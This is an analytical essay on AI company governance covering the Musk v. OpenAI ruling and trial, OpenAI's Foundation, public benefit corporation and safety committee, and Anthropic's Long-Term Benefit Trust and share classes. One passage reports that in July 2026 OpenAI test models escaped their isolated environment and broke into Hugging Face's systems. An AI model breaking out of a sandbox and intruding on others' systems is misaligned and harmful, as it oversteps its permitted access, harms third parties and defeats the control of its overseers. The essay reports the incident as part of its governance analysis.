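OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. The nonprofit was also a party to the 2019 agreement with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one model for a year. OpenAI could not make the model open source during that time. If Musk had proved that he donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source, this license would have been good evidence that OpenAI broke that condition.

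The ruling also quotes private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, shortly after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". The notes are embarrassing for OpenAI and show what Brockman was considering at the time, but they don't establish that Musk's donations had conditions.

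### Microsoft's alleged part

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He had to show that Microsoft gave OpenAI substantial help and actually knew, rather than merely suspected, that OpenAI was violating a duty. Microsoft had helped with $13 billion, supercomputers and a series of agreements that expanded its right to sell OpenAI's technology. Its first three investments entitled it to returns of up to $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, which add up to the $92 billion in its 2023 memo.

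Microsoft therefore focused on what it had known. Musk's best evidence was an early 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Two years later, Microsoft executives discussed how they were "effectively owning" what was presumably OpenAI, and Nadella wanted to think through Musk's view of a closed OpenAI.

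Microsoft had a reasonable answer, since OpenAI had promised in each agreement that the deal would not violate its obligations to anyone else, and no witness had testified to telling Microsoft about any duty to Musk. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two other claims against Microsoft but left this one for trial.

Her ruling is relevant to any company that licenses a charity's technology, because a partner that knows the charity is breaking its duties can be liable for helping, even if the contract contains the usual assurances. A company that licenses a model from a PBC faces much less risk from the balancing duty, since the PBC's directors will rarely have broken it.

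### A verdict about dates

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and ended on May 18. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Musk filed the suit in August 2024. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he needed to show that before August 2021 he had neither discovered the alleged wrong nor had good reason to discover it. He said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became known, in late 2022 or early 2023. That is hard to reconcile with his public comment in September 2020, after news of the exclusive GPT-3 license, that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman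 had also sent him the terms of the for-profit company in 2018.

The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim against OpenAI, according to Local News Matters. OpenAI won the case, but no court has found that its restructuring was faithful to its charitable purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were not parties to the case, so a finding about what Musk knew does not determine what action they could take.

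Even a victory for Musk would not have settled whether the company's products are dangerous, because a court can rule that a charity gave its assets to the wrong people without considering that question. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety and told them that a court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity but "that is not this trial", according to Law360.

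Gonzalez Rogers said she would follow her spoken dismissal with a brief written ruling. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory jury's verdict technically has no standing with a higher court. The appeal would therefore depend on the judge's own decision. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury.

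### The dispute over enforceability

Legal scholars agree that a PBC's directors have a lot of freedom, but they disagree about how directors will use it.

Hwang and Lund (2025) argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a clear purpose can partly replace the role of stockholders in an ordinary company. It gives managers direction and motivates employees, so a business can do well without owners monitoring it. They count Anthropic among such businesses, alongside the brewer Carlsberg and the watchmaker Rolex. They also cite research finding that about 0.9% of for-profit American hospitals closed each year, compared with about 0.2% of nonprofit ones.

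The hospital figures show that nonprofits last, but not that they keep to their purpose. Carlsberg's foundation also has an easier job than an AI company's directors. It spends its dividends on scientific research, so selling more beer helps it do more good, whereas selling more access to a dangerous model could defeat its developer's purpose.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find that fiduciary duties at OpenAI and Anthropic do not stop directors from putting the mission ahead of profit. They worry that people whom investors cannot remove will use their freedom recklessly. Their main warning comes from a licensing dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over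 Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's license.

Several US states sold their Unilever investments, the two sides went to court, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023.

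Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. The Ben & Jerry's story also supports a different conclusion, that the directors had too little power, since Unilever could override them. OpenAI's directors have a similar problem with Microsoft, which might sell access to customers the directors had refused.

Other scholars expect directors to give in to investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review, treats a drift toward profit as perhaps inevitable. By Fried and Reiter's account, it attributes much of this drift to employees who own stock and will care more about the value of their shares than about the mission. Developers can't easily ignore these employees, because competitors would gladly hire them.

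Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA makes the most specific legal criticism in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog. Goldblatt argues that Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, and protected their directors when they gave up some profit. Because OpenAI started with a public purpose and added profit, the same protection now covers its directors when they give up some of the mission. A goal as broad as benefiting humanity gives a court no benchmark for deciding whether they gave up too much.

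Not For Private Gain had given the attorneys general a similar warning in 2025. The campaign wrote that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to advance the mission unless OpenAI changed the default rules in its certificate. The attorneys general's condition on safety decisions partly answers this objection, but the ordinary balance still applies to commercial decisions that don't count as safety decisions.

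The critics seem to be right about the law. Section 365 doesn't make it harder to neglect the mission than to neglect profit, and the stockholders with the most money at stake have the best reason to sue. But Fried and Reiter are right that the law lets a determined board refuse a license, so much depends on who the directors are. Goldblatt reaches a similar conclusion from a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense and OpenAI did not visibly do so. He attributes the difference to the conviction of the companies' leaders, since OpenAI had the more elaborate legal structure.

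Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This would make it harder for executives to keep a warning like the power-grid memo from the directors. The directors' decisions would also be better informed, and therefore harder to challenge under section 365 if they approved the license anyway.

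## How OpenAI's nonprofit controls its business

OpenAI already has a board-level safety committee of the kind Fan and Nguyen propose. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, one level above the company that sells the models, and it can stop a release. OpenAI created it in May 2024, six months after the nonprofit's board tried to control the business by firing its chief executive.

### A nonprofit in charge of a partnership

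OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company created in 2019, was a partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, and the nonprofit was the general partner, the partner that runs the business. The nonprofit's board could therefore make any decision for the company, from choosing a chief executive to licensing a model.

In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of whom (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for OpenAI. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A license to Microsoft would presumably have counted as such a conflict once Microsoft became an investor. OpenAI stated that the mission came first in a big purple box at the start of its paperwork for investors and employees.

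Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the nonprofit's power under the 2019 structure as "management-level control" and the present arrangement as a significant downgrade. However, OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, one of the directors responsible, had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

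The board had the legal authority to fire Altman. At the Musk trial, Schizer, a nonprofit-law expert testifying for Musk, said a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, among other things, that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said no board could accept that. He was giving an opinion on assumed facts, so his testimony doesn't establish that Altman did these things.

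In practice, the board needed employees to run OpenAI, and although they had agreed to put the Charter ahead of their financial stakes, they were free to leave. One former employee, Campbell, testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating, according to trial coverage reposted by SarkariForms. An employee could want him back for that reason without thinking he had been right.

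Microsoft's license made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. Nadella said that month that Microsoft had the rights, people and computers to continue if OpenAI disappeared. Employees who moved to Microsoft could have kept working on much the same technology, whereas at most other companies they would have had to start again. If the board had held out, the charity might have kept legal control of a company with few employees, while the company's former staff built frontier models for Microsoft with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

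Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* says OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. Robert Weissman, one of the advocacy group's leaders, later called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. His criticism overlooks the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, which was an attempt to do so.

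The board's attempt to replace OpenAI's chief executive failed partly because it needed the cooperation of nearly everyone who worked for him. Holding back a single model requires much less cooperation, since researchers can keep working while the sales staff wait.

### The plan to separate the nonprofit

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional business with no caps on profits. In 2019 OpenAI had asked investors to accept that its mission might cost them their returns, but by 2024 investors could make their money conditional on a structure they preferred.

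In December 2024 OpenAI proposed having a new public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

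By then OpenAI had already dropped the separation, after "engagement and prompting" from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Charter had named nobody who could enforce its duty to humanity, but Jennings could act on humanity's behalf, and she used that position to bargain.

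### What the Foundation controls

The recapitalization of October 2025 gave the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the PBC's ordinary shares and a special class of shares called Class N. The ordinary shares determine how much money the Foundation gets. The Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, along with a right to remove them. Selling new shares to investors reduces the Foundation's 26% stake but does not affect its right to appoint directors.

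The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27. While the Foundation holds its Class N shares, the PBC needs its written approval to:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets as a whole;
- issue more Class N shares, or create other shares that vote on directors;
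- change its certificate or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm.

The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, and the state can then hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the agreement requires only notice, so the attorney general would have to go to court to stop the deal.

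Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate allows this by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, opponents of the Foundation would have needed about 90% of the shares it didn't own in October 2025. They would have needed Microsoft's support, because everyone else together held only about 47% of all shares. Even after a successful vote, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

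The Foundation is therefore well protected against outsiders. Its independence from the company is more doubtful, because at the recapitalization all its directors also sat on the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Nearly all the Foundation's directors would be voting to remove themselves if they voted to remove the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission.

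### The rule for safety decisions

The most important condition requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers every decision that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee make in that role. OpenAI had to put it in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it overrides the balancing of interests that Delaware law usually requires.

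Under this rule, a director can't vote to release a risky model because a delay would cost shareholders $5 billion, but can still argue that OpenAI needs the $5 billion to build safe AGI, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The Charter makes a similar argument for staying at the cutting edge. A director may make such arguments sincerely and sometimes be right, and a court would have difficulty telling whether the director's real concern was profit.

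OpenAI (2024) set up the committee with Altman as one of its four leaders and asked it to make recommendations to the full board within 90 days. That September, it became an independent oversight committee chaired by Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. The Decoder reported that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board", which left some doubt about whether it could act alone.

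The 2025 conditions remove most of that doubt. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI sets those thresholds in its frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under that policy, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and the committee oversees their decisions. The PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

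Kolter can't join the PBC's board while he chairs the committee, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The PBC must publish a report on its mission every year, which Delaware law doesn't require. Senior staff have to be available to California's attorney general at least quarterly.

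California can take a dispute over these terms to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. These conditions are therefore much stronger than a promise on a company website, which the company can edit. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, but they would first have to find out about it.

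### Does the power reach a license?

The conditions cover "model development and deployment" and the "release of models or AI systems", but don't mention licenses to partners. The committee's power over a license therefore depends on what OpenAI is licensing and how broadly one interprets "safety and security". The table gives the most natural reading of the published terms.

| Decision | Can the committee stop it? |
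|---|---|
| Release a new model in ChatGPT or OpenAI's API | Yes |
| Give a partner the weights of a new model | Probably, because the partner would deploy it |
| Sign up another cloud company to sell existing products | Only if the contract raises a safety or security issue |
| Give Microsoft a model that OpenAI keeps internal | Probably, but Microsoft may have a contractual right to it |
| Agree on prices, exclusivity or a revenue share | Probably not, unless the term affects safety |

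Suppose OpenAI received the $4 billion offer for the model that can help people sabotage power grids. The committee could reasonably refuse the license as an unsafe deployment, but management might call it a distribution contract for a model the committee had already approved. The published conditions don't specify who would settle that disagreement. The details are in the contract between the PBC and the nonprofit and in a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI had published by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

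Existing licenses are harder to stop. OpenAI announced Microsoft's new license terms one day after signing the agreement with California. The terms gave Microsoft rights even to models meant only for internal use. If the committee blocked the release of such a model, Microsoft could still ask for the model. The committee could tell OpenAI to refuse, but Microsoft, which did not sign the agreement with California, could then sue OpenAI for breaking the license.

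The Foundation as a whole might be able to block an exceptionally broad license. The PBC needs its approval for a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which startups' certificates of incorporation often define to include an exclusive license of nearly all the company's assets. If OpenAI's certificate does so, the PBC would need the Foundation's approval to grant such a license. Ordinary licenses, including non-exclusive ones as large as Microsoft's, would probably not need approval.

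Before 2025 the nonprofit had more direct power over OpenAI's most important license, the one to Microsoft, because Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI. The Foundation now has to rely on its safety powers and its choice of directors. This gives it less control over licensing, although the committee's power to halt a release is clearer than before.

### Evidence that the committee has delayed a model

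Soon after the recapitalization, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used its power, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. He answered the question at the Musk trial on May 12, 2026, testifying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that the committee's requests for more information had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

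Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit restrains the business. He was under oath, and his account is specific enough to contradict the claim that the nonprofit never imposes its values. But the public doesn't know which models were delayed, when, or for how long. His description would fit either a week's wait for a missing test result or a three-month delay to a product that customers had already ordered. The lack of pushback might mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays did little harm to the business.

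OpenAI's best-documented slowdown is less informative about the committee. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

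Neither that account nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions the committee. The committee may have played a part, but management could have ordered the slowdown on its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* concluded only that "something inside OpenAI still stopped a model going out of the door."

An incident a few weeks earlier had made the committee's limits clearer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Employees thus made an important safety decision well before any release. The committee's mandate covers development,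 so it could have ordered a halt, but only if someone had told it of the problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The critics' main complaint is that almost the same people sit on both boards. These directors serve the mission on the Foundation's board but balance it against profit on the PBC's, and they may not notice when they switch. The overlap matters less for safety decisions, where the mission-only rule applies to both boards, than for deciding what counts as a safety issue and for everything else, including most licensing terms.

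OpenAI promised that by late October 2026 a second director, in addition to Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July it added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both the nonprofit's board and the PBC's. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. A customer waiting for a new model has a reason to want it released, though that doesn't make either director unfit to serve. In September the campaign was still waiting for the second nonprofit-only director and for the PBC's first annual report.

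The committee also seems short of staff. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The committee's four members are part-time and depend on the company for information, so they will find it hard to challenge the company's own tests. At trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", though he was answering a question about safety researchers and may only have meant that the PBC employs them. The PBC must provide the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on how much. The committee could therefore get more help if the board's other directors agreed to insist on it.

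Dilution through sales of new shares is a weaker objection, because the Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors. But other shareholders could remove those directors more easily. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, opponents would need about 78% of the remaining shares instead of 90%.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation's warrant rewards speed. The warrant depends on a tenfold rise in the share price, which would require growth of about 17% a year for 15 years. If OpenAI measures the rise only at the end of that period, delaying one model by a few months should hardly matter, though the Foundation would still gain from rapid growth overall.

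OpenAI replies that the Foundation keeps control and has far more money for its mission, and it expects the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Taylor praised the new structure and acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its plan in discussions with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The reply is persuasive about near-term funding and legal control, but it doesn't address the objection that the people exercising that control also run the business.

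A stock market listing would add public investors to those pressing for growth. A listing alone would not end the Foundation's rights, which OpenAI can't remove without the Foundation's consent and notice to California. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). In September it ruled out listing that year, a decision that The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked to safety concerns. Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

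Weak investor demand may have contributed to the later IPO timetable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected.

OpenAI's prospectus was not yet public in early December 2026. US rules let a company keep its draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Companies going public must file their material contracts, as Anthropic did with its computing deals. OpenAI's filing could therefore disclose the contract that defines the committee's approval right, unless OpenAI decides the contract is not material or redacts the important parts.

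## How Anthropic's trust and founders share control

Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026, so outsiders know more about who controls Anthropic than about OpenAI's internal contracts. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. According to the prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and seven founders share that power. The trust elects most of the directors, and the founders have a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote.

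### Five classes of stock

Founders of technology companies often keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Anthropic has gone further by creating three classes of stock that carry votes but no claim on its profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT, which has one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, which has one share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
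| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |

The trust's Class T share does not expire. It gives the trustees no vote on mergers, shareholder proposals or the directors who fill the other seats, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

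The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company made up of seven co-founders: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei (his sister), Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them can decide how to vote the share. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the new arrangement was meant to shield them from outside shareholders.

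The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, which together come to roughly 10% of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but neither that nor the sale of new stock would reduce their 50.1%.

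If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as Class A. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no vote, but if one left, the other six could, and ordinary shareholders would then decide. The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Two people could therefore one day control more than half of the general vote, because they would be a majority of the three members needed to keep the share.

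Class E gives employees a vote on "specified protections" (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Employees can't use this vote to elect directors, but it may matter a great deal if the founders and the trust ever come into conflict.

Amazon, Google and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund hold Class N shares. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright and set up in October 2026 to give money away. It started with 846.8 million shares, about 5% of Anthropic. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by a further 50% above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI and the right to choose its directors, Anthropic's fund has only a stake.

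People who buy Class A shares on the stock market get one vote per share, but according to the prospectus, they generally can't change the result of any shareholder vote or board election "regardless of how they vote".

### The trustees

The trust has five seats, and trustees had filled four of them when Lichtenberg listed the members in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
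- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and adviser to the US government on national security, who joined in October.

Trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's public description, quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the rules as described, investors can't fill the trust with friendly members, but nobody outside the trust can vote out a bad trustee.

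*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the LTBT is legally a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to give someone else the right to enforce it. The LTBT's agreement gave that right to Anthropic and to groups of long-standing stockholders, so the company the trustees oversee and its investors would be best placed to sue if the trustees neglected the public.

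According to Popular AI's account of the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or day-to-day management, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic consults the trustees on changes to its frontier safety policy and sends them reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it.

The trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions. Under the certificate of incorporation that applied shortly before the offering, loops found, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to object and, if the company ignores them, to work through the directors they elected, but it doesn't give them a veto.

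Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. The current membership supports this view, since none of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, though Anthropic describes their expertise as covering AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, was an original trustee but left in April 2024.

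Bernanke's experience of running a powerful institution may be more useful for choosing directors than experience in neural network research. The lack of AI specialists would matter more when the trustees received notice that Anthropic was about to give another company a powerful model. They would have to judge the danger quickly, mostly from information Anthropic gave them. Stubbs's appointment helps somewhat, since he has technical training and advises the government on security.

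### From the 2023 plan to a majority

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit properly at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones.

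The trust had trouble keeping its seats filled. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, left in December 2023, and Christiano followed four months later. Critics soon complained that the trust had replaced neither. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, later left around the time that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. In a parting statement that Anthropic published, Robinson said he was impressed by how well the company's commitment to safety had endured as it grew. His praise is weak evidence of that commitment, because departing members rarely criticize an organization in its own announcement. Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee in October 2026.

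The board eventually grew to seven seats, of which the trust could fill four. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Jay Kreps, a software executive. According to loops, which inferred from the other seats that the trust had chosen Liddell, the appointment gave the trust four of the seven directors. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7.

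The trust's directors held a majority for only a few weeks. The board then shrank to six people, three of whom the trust had elected. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could therefore have won a vote against all the trust's directors if Daniela and Razavi agreed with him.

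No such vote is publicly known, and the trust could have restored its majority at any time by appointing someone. But the seat stayed empty through the months when Anthropic was preparing its new share structure and public offering. The trust exists to control the board at important moments, so it should have treated the vacancy as urgent.

### Who decides

The table separates what the prospectus establishes about three kinds of decision from what outsiders have had to infer.

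| Decision | Established | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Electing a director | The trust elects the majority; Founder LLC normally decides the rest | Founder LLC probably gained control of the seat that preferred shareholders used to fill |
| Changing the trust's powers | Employees have votes on certain limited matters | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Approving a large license | The board oversees the company; the trust has no authority over strategy | The trustees get notice if the license transfers a sufficiently capable model |

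The trust and Founder LLC share control most clearly in director elections. Between them, they can elect every director, but neither can remove directors the other elected. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, the directors they elected could dismiss him as chief executive, because a company's board chooses its senior officers. They couldn't remove him from the board, however, so he might still vote on his successor's plans.

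The founders also have some influence over who becomes a candidate. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies as one because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees don't have to accept the committee's suggestions for the board seats they fill.

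Neither the trust nor Founder LLC would vote on an ordinary license. If Anthropic received the $4 billion offer for the model that can help people sabotage power grids, its managers would negotiate the terms, and the board would probably want to approve a contract that large. Shareholders might get a vote if the license were so broad that it amounted to selling substantially all of the company's assets, but few licenses are nearly that broad. Management and the board also decide whether to limit a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

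If the offer gave the cloud company the model's weights, Anthropic would be transferring the model and would have to notify the trust first, provided the model was capable enough and the notice rule still applied after the public offering. If the cloud company only sold access while Anthropic ran the model, that might not count as a transfer, and Anthropic might not have to notify the trust. Customers could get the same help with sabotage either way, but the distinction is still sensible because weights are so hard to get back.

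After receiving notice, the trustees could ask their directors to reject the license and could replace any who refused. They would need enough time to do this before Anthropic signed. A majority of directors could turn down the $4 billion with little legal risk.

In October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust had chosen both for the board. They might well see the safety team's evidence before the other directors, so the trust could learn indirectly about a dangerous license even if the company didn't have to give it notice.

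### Can anyone overrule the trust?

The longest-running criticism of the LTBT is that it might lose its powers if it tried to use them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Critics at the time feared that outside investors might tolerate the trust while it appointed agreeable directors but abolish it if it blocked a profitable product.

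Removing the trust's powers reportedly required a vote of 85%, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose votes count and whether the trustees must also agree. Loops found that the certificate in force before the offering allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of several share classes. Nothing in the certificate let shareholders act alone. Loops presumed that the trust's own agreement allowed some large majority to dissolve the trust. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that might limit how the trust uses its share.

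The summary of share classes in the final prospectus contains no 85% test. It states that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them.

This would be a large change from requiring an 85% vote of shareholders. If that threshold applied to today's general vote, the founders, with 50.1%, would also need about 70% of the Class A votes, and investors could not reach 85% without the founders. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need to persuade only their own staff, not investors.

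His reading fits the design of the share classes. Anthropic would have little reason to create a class of stock that excludes the founders, pays nothing and votes on only a few matters unless those matters were important and it wanted someone besides the founders to consent to them. Changing the trust's powers is an obvious candidate. The protection provided by the employees' vote depends on the size of the majority the founders need. Winning over half of the employees who vote would be much easier than winning over two-thirds of all employees.

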